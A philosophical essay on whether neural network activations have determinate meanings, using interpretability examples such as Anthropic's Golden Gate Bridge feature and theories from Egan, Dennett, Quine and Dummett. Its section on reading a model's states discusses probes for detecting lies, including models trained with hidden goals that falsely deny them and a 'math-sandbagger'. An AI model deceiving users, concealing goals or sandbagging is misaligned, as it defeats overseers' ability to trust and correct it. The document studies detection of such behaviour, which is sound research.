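# Whether the internal states of neural networks have determinate meanings, and whether use can show what they are

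## What it means to say that a network's internal state represents something

A neural network is a computer system that learns a task from examples by gradually adjusting a very large set of numbers, instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, often report that some pattern of numbers inside a network "represents" a bridge, a date or the truth of a sentence. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true of a brain. Networks are an unusually good test case because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, computing resources are the only limit on what researchers can record and alter inside them. The dispute is over whether there is a fact about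 what such a pattern means, what could make it a fact, and whether the way a network uses the pattern could reveal it.

### Activations, layers and directions

Most of the networks at issue are language models. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the standard design, in which the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list with information from other tokens, so the list for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can reflect that "it" refers to the class. The network computes the probabilities from the last layer's output. The list that the network computes at one layer for one input is called an *activation*. Activations change with the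 input, but the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted, do not.

An activation is a list of numbers, and it fixes a point in a space with one dimension for each number, just as three numbers fix a point in a room. A *direction* is a line through that space. Many researchers adopt the working hypothesis that a network stores one piece of information along each of many directions, and that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly that information is present. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for many more at almost right angles, so a network could store far more items than there are numbers in the list.

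Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic searched for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They labelled one direction "Golden Gate Bridge" because the passages on which it was most active were essentially all references to that bridge. The paper's reissue, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), gives further evidence for the label. When the team fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, this direction had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary for each language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the team had built the dictionary from text alone. When they forced the direction to ten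 times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public try a version with the direction turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version told users who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical or computational state that represents something, from its *content*, what it represents. With a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" for both. A feature is sometimes a direction inside the model and sometimes a thing outside it, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The blog post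 *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of single papers that use the word both ways. The confusion matters because "which part of the network carries this content?" and "what content does this part carry?" are separate research questions that may need different methods.

Templeton's team identified the vehicle exactly in the case of the bridge direction, which has an index number in their dictionary. The label specifies the content much less precisely, since at least four candidates fit it.

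- The bridge itself, a steel structure at the mouth of San Francisco Bay.
- The name as a string, meaning the letters "Golden Gate Bridge" in that order, whatever they happen to stand for.
- Text about the bridge. This is a property that a passage has when the bridge is its topic, in any wording.
- A raised chance of certain next words, "San Francisco" or "toll" for instance.

The four usually occur together, so the label seems harmless, but in unusual cases some occur without the others. A review of a café called the Golden Gate Bridge would contain the name but be about coffee. A guidebook can describe the orange suspension bridge north of San Francisco without naming it. If players in a parlour game have to describe the bridge without its usual vocabulary, their descriptions are about the bridge, but the words that would usually come next are unlikely.

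Anthropic's multilingual result counts against the English string, because the Chinese and Greek names share no letters with the English one. Its photograph result counts against a list of names in many languages, since a photograph need not contain any name. It also counts against "text about the bridge", unless we widen that candidate to "input about the bridge". When Anthropic turned the direction up, the model became more likely to talk about the bridge. We would expect this on the next-word candidate, but also on the others, since a model that has the bridge as its topic is more likely to produce words about it.

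A thing and the text about it are the hardest pair to separate. Williams (2025) gives an example in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A model answers "Warsaw" when a user asks for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, the news is slow to spread, and nobody retrains the model. If the model's task is to name the actual capital, "Warsaw" is now a mistake. If its task is to predict the likeliest next word, "Warsaw" is still a good prediction, because people still write it. Similarly, if a crew painted the bridge blue overnight, an internal state with the content *the bridge is orange* would become false, while a state with the content *texts about the bridge mention orange* would still be accurate.

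Williams also proposes an experiment. "Sydney" may well appear alongside "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, so the pattern of which cities are capitals differs in places from the pattern of which words appear together. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves its performance more. What counts as good performance depends on the model's task, so researchers would first need to establish what that task is.

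### Why content requires the possibility of error

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes several working notions of representation. In the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which means whatever it is statistically dependent on. Heart rate carries information about excitement in this sense, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. But a state carries information about many things at once, and statistical dependence doesn't determine which of them is its content. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture.

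Information also cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and then reaches left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the visual states carry as much information about location as they did before, in flipped form. Jerry Fodor made a related point in the 1980s, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to machine learning. Suppose a brain state occurs when its owner sees a dog, and occasionally when the owner sees a horse in bad light. We want to call the horse cases mistakes. But if the state represents whatever causes it, its content is *dog or horse in bad light*, and it never misrepresents. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. For this reason, philosophers often hold that a state must be able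 to misrepresent in order to represent at all (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*).

The Golden Gate Bridge direction raises the same problem as the horse cases. An object alone is neither right nor wrong, so activity in the direction can be right or wrong only if it means something like "the bridge is under discussion". The direction is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. That activity is an error if the content is the bridge, but if the content is something broader, such as famous sights of San Francisco, the activity is correct and the label is too narrow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible explanations, including that weak activity indicates low confidence, that other directions interfere, and that the label is slightly off. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by another interpretability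 researcher, estimates from Anthropic's own graph that the label fits less than a tenth of the occasions on which the direction is active at all. Counting activations can't settle whether the rest are mistakes, low-confidence guesses or correct uses of some other content.

### Probes, interventions and two kinds of use

One of the two basic tools for investigating a state is a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. To find out whether a network registers that the subject of a sentence is plural, a researcher trains a probe on activations from sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, then tests it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry that information.

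In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an activation while the network is running and observes what changes downstream. If erasing the information about grammatical number makes the network write "the keys is", the network was relying on that information. Forcing the bridge direction to ten times its maximum was also an intervention.

Interventions matter because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. An intervention gives evidence of *internal use*, the effect that a state has on later processing inside the system. Geiger and colleagues note that many philosophers tie content to a state's whole causal role, which includes its causes as well as its effects. *Outward use*, by contrast, is what a system does with words and outputs across all the inputs it could receive, and an observer could in principle chart it without examining the system's internal states.

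Two systems can match in outward use and have nothing in common inside. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a giant table that stores a language model's response to every input in some large set. Within that set, the table and the model give identical answers about the bridge, but the table contains only entries and has nothing like the model's bridge direction. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends on outward use alone has to treat the two alike.

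Together, the two tools can show that a state carries information and affects behaviour, but Millière and Buckner warn that such a state may still not be the sort of thing that can be correct or incorrect about anything. A standard of correctness has to come from a theory of what gives states their content.

### No content, no single content, or no way to tell

There are three separate questions about the bridge direction: whether it has any content, whether that content is determinate, and whether anyone could find out what it is. A sceptic might hold that the direction is only a step in a calculation and represents nothing. Someone else might grant that it represents something bridge-related but deny that any fact determines whether that is the bridge itself or text about the bridge. A third person might believe that it has exactly one content, which no test would ever reveal. All three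 might say "we don't know what it means", but they would be making different claims.

A state's content is *underdetermined* when the available evidence fits several candidates, whether or not there is a fact about which is right. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small example. Language models received a secret bit, 0 or 1, and had to report it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either. On rival cases, for a model that lied every time, this probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the true bit, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Because the two labels are opposites in rival cases, the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so the low score does not show that the model had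 hidden or lost the truth. New probes trained on both kinds of case recovered the true bit with a score of 1.000. However, these probes had more examples to learn from, and they may have been reading a retained copy of the input, since the bit was in the prompt, so their success does not settle what the state represents.

The same would be true of the bridge direction if a researcher had tested it only on English travel writing, where the name and the topic nearly always occur together. Testing it on the café review and the guidebook would provide the missing evidence.

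*Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that no fact of any kind settles which of several contents is right. The idea is best known from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who applied it to the translation of languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes his "no fact of the matter" from a mere shortage of evidence. Quine's example is a belief in the essential nobility of man, which can be hard to tell from lip service. He held that in some such cases nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in what the person does or would do, determines whether they have the belief. For the bridge direction, indeterminacy would mean that a researcher could run every possible input and intervention, learn the complete history of the model's training, and still find nothing that made *the bridge* a better answer than *text about the bridge*.

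### Why it matters for reading a model's states

Some researchers hope to catch a dishonest model by examining its activations. Williams and colleagues point out that this presupposes the model has beliefs and intentions, which are states with content. On the usual definitions, a lie requires that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, and deception requires an intention to mislead. A direction that is active on text about lying might have the content *this passage concerns deception* rather than *I am now deceiving the user*. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

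Recent probes are good at detecting lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a probe on eight models, each with a hidden goal, and measured how well it separated false denials of that goal from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. The probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, where 50% is chance. It clearly failed on only one, the "math-sandbagger", where it scored 63%. The paper's explanation is that the probe was working properly and that this model, despite its training, did not necessarily believe in that context that it had the hidden goal. When the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, the score rose to 93%.

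That explanation may well be right, but it assumes that there was something the model believed, which makes either "the probe misread the model" or "the model sincerely denied it" true, but not both.

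## Realism and anti-realism about what internal states mean

*Semantic realism* is the view that a claim about meaning can be true whether or not anyone could verify it. Many people would take a realist line on the math-sandbagger, saying that it either believed it had a hidden goal or didn't, even if no test could show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) illustrates the general idea with the sentence "Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon". No evidence will ever bear on that sentence, but a realist thinks it is true or false. A semantic realist thinks the same of "the bridge direction means the bridge, not text about the bridge".

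Realism about what internal states mean is a different claim from realism about the external world. Someone can hold that the bridge exists whatever anyone thinks about it and still deny that there is any fact about what the bridge direction means. The content of a network's state depends on the network, which is itself something like a mind, so when realists call that content "independent of minds", they mean that it doesn't depend on what researchers believe it to be.

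Anthropic's researchers could compute the bridge direction, record its activity and turn it up, so it is hard to deny that the direction exists and has effects. Someone who accepts this realism about the vehicle can still be an anti-realist about its content, although Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call that combination "uneasy bedfellows". Vehicles also raise indeterminacy problems of their own.

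Michael Dummett, the best-known semantic anti-realist, tied understanding to the ability to recognise evidence, and so rejected truths that nobody could verify. Most anti-realists who write about brains and networks start instead from the purposes people have when they ascribe content.

### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan begins with a device that adds. Explaining it requires two mappings. The first identifies the vehicles, which are the states that matter for the process, by grouping the device's physical states, for instance by treating a range of voltages as one numeral. The second gives the vehicles content by assigning numbers to those numerals. Egan thinks the vehicles are as real as anything in a well-confirmed science, but takes a different view of content about the outside world.

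Egan's main example is the internal state that makes a frog flick out its tongue. Philosophers disagree about whether it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. She thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. *Fly* is the natural choice for explaining the frog's role in its environment, and *small dark moving thing* is better for explaining how its visual system works.

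Egan's "theory proper" contains the mathematical function a system computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the facts about which outside conditions normally go with which internal states. She holds that this is enough to explain why the frog usually gets its meal and sometimes doesn't. She treats content as an "intentional gloss" added to the theory ("intentional" here means being about something). The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability being explained, such as seeing or catching prey. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan adds that the gloss also lets us sort a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. On her view, states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

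On Egan's view, the theory proper of the bridge direction would contain its coordinates, the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers. "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a gloss. Whether the direction's weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks counts as a mistake would depend on the gloss, and nothing beyond our purposes would make one gloss the correct one. But Egan says that a system's states can represent stock prices only if they track the market, and by the same rule nobody could gloss the bridge direction as the price of wheat.

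A reader of the summary objected that the distinction between theory and gloss fails because calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. Egan replied that scientists do describe the ability they want to explain in terms of content, but it doesn't follow that their explanation uses content too. Her reply seems right on that point, but she also concedes that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic, so an interpreter's interests help determine which correlations enter the theory proper.

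### Content as what a good predictor would ascribe

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts from the behaviour of a whole system, which we can try to predict by treating the system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and expect it to act on them. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. It works on people nearly all the time, on most mammals, and on a chess computer that doesn't take your knight because doing so would lose it a rook. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. He therefore holds that belief is objective, but that we can discern it only by adopting the strategy.

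In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what kind of objectivity this is. He prints a row of black bars on a grid of 900 dots and adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Black bars, with the following exceptions" takes fewer if there are few exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He holds that beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour, and compares them to centres of gravity, which physicists rightly take seriously even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open.

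Dennett's account is about whole systems, so it has to be extended to cover a single direction in a network's activations. Presumably the direction has whatever content figures in the best compact prediction of what the model does. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge direction, one could predict the model's descriptions of itself from "it takes itself to be the Golden Gate Bridge", which is far shorter than a list of token probabilities. If interpreting the direction as *the bridge* and as *text about the bridge* gave equally good predictions in every case, Dennett would say that no deeper fact settles which interpretation is right.

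### Useful fictions and useful instruments

A fictionalist thinks that "this direction represents the bridge" is literally false, because nothing in the network represents anything, but helpful to say. Drayson (2021) explains in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that fictionalists value some ways of talking for properties other than truth.

Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, says fictionalism is attractive because it seems to avoid the hard problem of saying what gives a brain state its content, while keeping a way of talking that scientists find useful. He then objects that fictionalists don't avoid the problem in the end, and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. The second objection has force. If a direction in a model's activations isn't about a bridge, it is odd that the fiction that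 it is should help anyone predict what the model will write next.

Another worry about fictionalism is that a fiction needs people who go along with it, and going along with a fiction seems to require thoughts with content. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks human thoughts are fictions too. Someone who is a fictionalist only about networks avoids it, but then has to explain what people have that networks lack.

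Constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen developed in 1980, is more cautious. On this view, science aims at theories that get the observable results right, and we can accept such a theory without believing what it says about things we can't observe. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers with this attitude could use the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, for prediction and control, without claiming that they are the model's own concepts. A constructive empiricist would use the bridge direction to flag passages about the bridge, or to steer the model towards the subject, but would suspend judgement on whether the model has a concept of the bridge.

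This attitude is compatible with semantic realism because it suspends judgement rather than denying anything. There might be a fact about what the direction means, but people can use the direction without forming a belief about that fact. The case is also a little unusual for constructive empiricism, which philosophers usually discuss in connection with unobservable things like electrons. Researchers can read every number in an activation, but they can't read off whether a learned direction is a unit the model itself uses or only a convenient way for them to divide up its activity.

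Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They attribute this mainly to the field's vocabulary still being new. A writer who uses a word like "encodes" may or may not be making a claim about how the model works.

### Does content explain anything?

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument that content explains nothing. On this reconstruction, content explains something only if it belongs to the theory proper, and it belongs there only if it meets two demands.

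- It must be *essential*. Scientists must sort states into kinds partly by their content, so that a change of content would be a change in the system itself.
- It must be *naturalistic*. Some relation that we can describe without mentioning meanings or anyone's purposes must determine it.

Egan thinks that content is neither essential nor naturalistic. She argues that it isn't essential because scientists sort states by the mathematical function they compute. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, an early stage smooths the image and computes how sharply brightness changes, which helps to find edges. The same calculation could run on input from a different sense, which would change the content but not the mathematics. She uses the example of the frog to argue that content isn't naturalistic. Every relation that philosophers have proposed is compatible with several contents, and she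 says that scientists choose among them to suit their explanations.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, finds neither point persuasive. Orlandi argues that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide what they represent. Orlandi also argues that the claim that the same kind of state could have had another content assumes that states with different contents can be of the same kind, which realists dispute. Orlandi compares such states to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where.

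Heemskerk's reply is more ambitious. He grants both demands and offers a case that he thinks meets them, an experiment on face recognition in macaques that Le Chang and Doris Tsao published in 2017. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (the positions of landmarks such as the hairline and eyes) and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. They found that a face cell in effect multiplies each number by a weight specific to that cell and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute a dot product, and each brain area they studied contains some of both, so neither the type of calculation nor the location distinguishes the two kinds. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao told them apart by content.

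He argues that a change of content would change the system. He imagines that all faces become as flat as mannequins', that each face emits its own sound, and that the shape cells somehow come to track the sounds. The animal then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them by a different calculation.

As for the second demand, Heemskerk argues that the system itself limits what its states can mean, whatever a researcher's purposes are. Earlier stages must be able to detect the property a state represents, and later stages must be able to decode it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals can't register anything above 50. A researcher with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so the difference between them isn't part of the state's content.

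Egan could answer that two cells that multiply a face by different numbers are arguably computing different functions. Heemskerk considers this and replies that only the outside property each cell responds to explains why it has the numbers it has. But Egan's theory proper already includes facts about which outside conditions go with which states, so she could agree and still see no need for content. Heemskerk thinks those facts are too broad, since faces usually come with hands, and hands play no part in recognising a face. His two limits do narrow down which information the animal can use, but information cannot be wrong, so something else would have to make it the case that a shape cell has *misrepresented* a face. Chang and Tsao also showed only that researchers could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells. As Heemskerk says, it is still a hypothesis that the macaque's brain decodes them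 in the same way.

Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't justify the labels people use. Heemskerk concedes that *face* is a gloss in this study, because Chang and Tsao never gave the word a technical definition. The content he defends is a very specific arrangement of landmarks, for which ordinary language has no word. By that standard, "Golden Gate Bridge" is probably a gloss too. If the direction has a determinate content, that content may be a property nobody has named.

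### One state, two contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, reach a conclusion close to Egan's by a different argument. They start from a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues in which two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. On each trial a cue told the monkey whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of things. But on the same trials, the neurons' combined activity varied along one direction in the space of possible activity with the dots' movement, and along another, at nearly a right angle to the first, with their colour.

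A pair of imaginary neurons shows how this is possible. Let *X* be the movement and *Y* the colour, and suppose the neurons fire at these rates:

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*

*n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*

Adding the two neurons' rates gives *X*, and subtracting the second from the first gives *Y*, but neither neuron alone is enough to determine the movement or the colour. The pair encodes both, just as a single activation in a language model may have components along the bridge direction and many others.

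Hacohen and Vishne then argue that representation is exclusive, meaning that a state that represents one thing represents only that thing. A state with the content *red* is mistaken when the dots are green. A state with the content *red or moving left* is correct if those green dots are moving left, so it can't also have the content *red*. One state can therefore represent both movement and colour only relative to something, in the way that a person could have one legal spouse under the law of one country and a different one under the law of another. The contents could be relative to, for example, two biological functions or two effects on later processing. But both functions are present together, and nothing in nature selects one over the other. A researcher can select one by attending to it, so they conclude that the content depends in part on the researcher's choice. They limit this conclusion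 to the representations that neuroscientists talk about, and don't claim that thoughts have no content of their own.

One way for a realist to resist is to deny that there is a single vehicle of content. If each direction is a separate vehicle, each can have one content and the puzzle disappears. Hacohen and Vishne reply that a direction usually depends on the activity of many neurons, so the vehicle has to be the whole population. This reply is less convincing for language models, where researchers routinely label directions.

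The other weak point is the last step, where the marriage comparison seems to work against Hacohen and Vishne. Someone can be married to Alice under French law whether or not anybody is thinking about French law. Similarly, it might be a fact that a state represents red relative to the mechanism that reads off colour, with no interpreter involved. A realist who accepts contents of this relative kind can agree with nearly everything Hacohen and Vishne say about the monkeys, but deny that the contents depend on a researcher.

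### Two interpreters, or none

The views differ on two test cases. In the first, the bridge has been repainted blue, and two people with different purposes ascribe different contents to the same state. A safety auditor, who wants to know whether a model has false beliefs about the world, reads the state as *the bridge is orange*. An engineer who studies next-word prediction reads it as *texts about the bridge mention orange*. In the second case, an automated system trains a network, runs it for a year and deletes it, and nobody ever examines its internal states.

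| View | The auditor says the state is now false, the engineer says it is still accurate | Nobody ever interprets the network |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic realism | They disagree, and at least one is wrong | Its states had whatever contents they had |
| Egan's deflationary account | Both can be right, each relative to a purpose | Its states had causes and effects but no content |
| Dennett's intentional stance | The better predictor is right, and a tie leaves nothing to be right about | It had content if its behaviour fits a compact description in terms of beliefs |
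| Fictionalism | Both say something false that may be useful | Its states represented nothing |
| Constructive empiricism | Each can use a reading without believing it | The question stays open |

Egan's verdict on the auditor and the engineer is easy to accept when the subject is a frog, but less so when the question is whether a model lied. A developer might prefer a gloss on which the model's denial was sincere, and a regulator one on which it wasn't. If both glosses served a genuine explanatory purpose, no further fact would decide between them. Egan could reply that the developer and the regulator would still agree on everything in the theory proper, including everything the model is going to do. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but it doesn't tell the regulator whether the model lied.

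Egan has to say that the uninterpreted network could fail at its task but could never misrepresent anything. She has to say the same about every frog that snapped at a falling leaf before there were biologists, except that a biologist can supply a gloss for the frog afterwards. A realist will object that this gets the order of explanation backwards, since the frog's mistake was the same whether or not anyone ever described it.

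Dennett is much closer to the realist here, because he thinks a pattern can exist without anyone having found it. But he also thinks there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern", so the network's content must be discernible in principle to some possible observer. A semantic realist allows that a state could have a content that no observer could ever work out.

### What each side has to explain

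If a network's states have contents independently of interpreters, something about the network must give them those contents. Realists have proposed a state's causes, history, function and later effects, and Landau and Keren favour combining what produces a state with what the system is set up to do with it. Until one of these proposals explains, without appealing to anyone's purposes, why a state means *the bridge* rather than *text about the bridge*, realists are confident that the state has a determinate meaning but can't say what gives it that meaning.

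Anti-realists have to explain why some ascriptions work so much better than others. Orlandi asks why, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out whatever makes them reach for an umbrella and not whatever makes them giggle. The realist can simply answer that something in them represents rain. Egan compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature. The number in 20°C is only our way of locating a physical property on a scale, and the thing we measure doesn't contain it. Orlandi doubts that anything in the ascription of beliefs corresponds to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the repainted bridge gives a reason for doubt. The auditor and the engineer disagree about whether a state is true, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature never conflict.

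Still, Egan can explain why ascriptions succeed. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" predicts well because the direction's activity reliably correlates with the bridge, and that correlation is part of the theory proper. Dennett can say that the label captures a real pattern. Fictionalists have a harder time explaining why a label learned from text also fits the direction's activity on photographs, which would be surprising if the label were only a story.

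A constructive empiricist can decline to explain the success, but anyone who relies on an instrument needs to know when it will stop working. Joshi and colleagues make this point against researchers who judge methods only by practical results. Good results on one set of prompts support a prediction about new prompts only if they rule out other accounts of the model's internals that would have done equally well on the first set but would fail on the new prompts.

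## Verificationist accounts of understanding and their two readings

A researcher who claims that a direction means the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than text about the bridge, ought to be able to say what result would show it. If they can't, we may suspect that they don't know what they are claiming. Verificationism about understanding generalises this suspicion. It holds that to understand a statement is to be able to recognise what would verify it. A verificationist might mean that understanding consists entirely in this ability, or only that the ability is how understanding shows itself. The difference between these readings matters most when no test can distinguish two contents.

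### From the Vienna Circle to Dummett

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, gave verificationism its best-known form. Under their verification principle, the meaning of a factual statement is the method of finding out whether it is true, and a statement has no factual meaning if no possible observation could bear on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, concluded that "the external world is real" and its denial are both pseudo-statements.

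Carnap also tried to show in detail how statements about the world get their meaning from experience. As Quine (1969) recounts in *Epistemology Naturalized*, Carnap outlined a way in 1928 to rebuild talk of physical things from sense experience, logic and set theory, but by 1936 he had settled for explaining new terms only partially. He did this by giving some sentences that follow from sentences containing the new term, and others that imply sentences containing it.

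The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* traces Dummett's version to the later Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use and to intuitionism, a school of mathematics which holds that only a proof can make a mathematical statement true. A realist thinks Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, could be true simply because each of those numbers happens to be such a sum, even if there were no proof to find. An intuitionist thinks nothing would make it true in that case, and so has no reason to assume in advance that it is either true or false. The assumption that every statement is either true or false is the principle of *bivalence*.

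Dummett extended this pattern to ordinary language, with evidence in place of proof. The result is milder than the Vienna Circle's principle. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (Dummett 1991), verifying a statement can take observation, argument or both, and some evidence can later be defeated. A statement can be true even if nobody has verified it, provided somebody could have. Dummett also accepts that statements we can't decide are meaningful. He thinks we understand them, but that realists misdescribe what our understanding consists in.

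### The manifestation and acquisition arguments

Semantic realism combines two theses, which the symposium *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976) states separately. The first is that the meaning of a sentence lies in its truth conditions, the conditions under which it is true. The second is that such a condition can hold even when it is impossible to verify that it does. Together they imply that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true, whether or not anyone could find out if it is. Dummett's *manifestation argument* is that nobody could have such knowledge when verification is impossible.

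1. If understanding a sentence is knowing its truth condition, we must be able to say what that knowledge consists in.
2. It can't always consist in the ability to state the condition in other words, because the speaker has to understand those words too.
3. Where a speaker can't state the knowledge, our only ground for ascribing it is what the speaker does with the sentence.
4. Our language contains sentences that we have no method of deciding, even in principle.
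5. Knowing the truth condition of such a sentence can't be the ability to recognise the condition whenever it holds, because nobody has that ability. Nor can it be the ability to recognise the condition in favourable cases only, because the condition might also hold in the others.
6. So nothing a speaker does could fully show a grasp of a truth condition that can hold undetected, and understanding must consist in something else.

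Dummett calls the realist's hidden knowledge "a piece of mythology" because it combines features that don't belong together. It is supposed to guide us just as a stated rule would, although nobody has stated it. He names three main ways in which undecidable sentences enter the language: talk of the past and of remote places, generalisations over infinite totalities, and statements about what would have happened. The last kind is more common than it looks, because we often understand a property through a test that would reveal it, and then assume that a thing has or lacks the property even if nobody ever carries out the test, as people routinely do when they label directions in a neural network.

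The *acquisition argument* is about learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock".

1. Children learn what sentences mean from the way competent speakers use them.
2. Competent speakers can respond only to conditions that they can detect.
3. So a child never observes a link between a sentence and a condition that no speaker can detect.
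4. If the meaning of the Socrates sentence were such a link, no child could learn it.
5. Children do come to understand such sentences, so their meaning must be something else.

Realists have a good reply to both arguments. A child learns "Socrates", "sneezed" and the past tense from ordinary cases, and can then combine them to understand a sentence about a sneeze that nobody could detect. Dummett answers that the past tense and the other devices of combination are what bring undecidable sentences into the language, so the realist still has to say what understanding those devices consists in. The encyclopedia suggests that a learner could pick up the idea of undetectable truth from the word "or". Nearly everyone accepts that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even, though nobody will ever know which. If so, one of the two statements is true and undetectable. This example works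 less well against Dummett than it first seems, because he counts a statement as true if someone could have verified it, and a patient enough observer could have counted the dinosaurs.

Other critics attack step 3 of the manifestation argument for relying only on what people do and say. The encyclopedia describes experiments in which most university students accept "all vehicles have wheels; bikes are vehicles; so bikes have wheels" but reject the same inference about boats. Judging by their answers, they don't follow the rule of logic. But they respond more slowly and less confidently to the boat version, and their skin conductance rises. The psychologist Wim De Neys takes this as evidence that they detect the conflict between logic and fact without acting on it. If he is right, some understanding doesn't appear in people's answers.

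This objection has more force for neural networks, because researchers can examine internal use directly. But Dummett could answer it by widening step 3 to include anything that anyone could record, inside the system or outside it. A condition that can hold beyond all possible evidence would still make no difference to the recordings.

### What is known, and what shows it

Crispin Wright's *Strawson on Antirealism* (1979) separates two easily confused questions: what someone who understands a sentence knows, and what behaviour shows that they understand it. The two readings of verificationism differ over how the answers are related.

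On the *anti-realist reading*, understanding a statement is nothing more than being able to verify it. Someone who understands the Socrates sentence knows what evidence would support it, such as a jailer's diary, and what would count against it, but knows nothing further about its meaning. If no possible evidence favours one of two contents over the other, no fact does either.

On the *realist reading*, the same ability shows that a person understands, or is part of understanding, but what the person grasps is the truth condition. By treating the diary as evidence, they show that they know what it would be for Socrates to have sneezed, which he might have done with nobody there to hear. Wright presents the anti-realist's challenge as a demand to explain how the two answers fit together. The realist has to explain how recognising evidence shows that we know a condition that may hold undetected,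 rather than a lesser one that we can always detect.

We can apply these readings to two separate questions about a network, each with a different verifier. When a researcher claims that a direction means P, researchers verify the claim. When we ask whether the model itself understands P, the relevant ability is the model's own ability to recognise evidence for P.

On the anti-realist reading, a researcher who labels a direction *the bridge* knows all there is to know about what the label means if she knows which inputs and interventions would support it and which would count against it. If one researcher says the direction means the bridge and another says it means text about the bridge, but they accept exactly the same tests for both labels, then on this reading they are making the same claim in different words. A realist would say that they might be making different claims, one of which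 is false, and that their tests can't show which.

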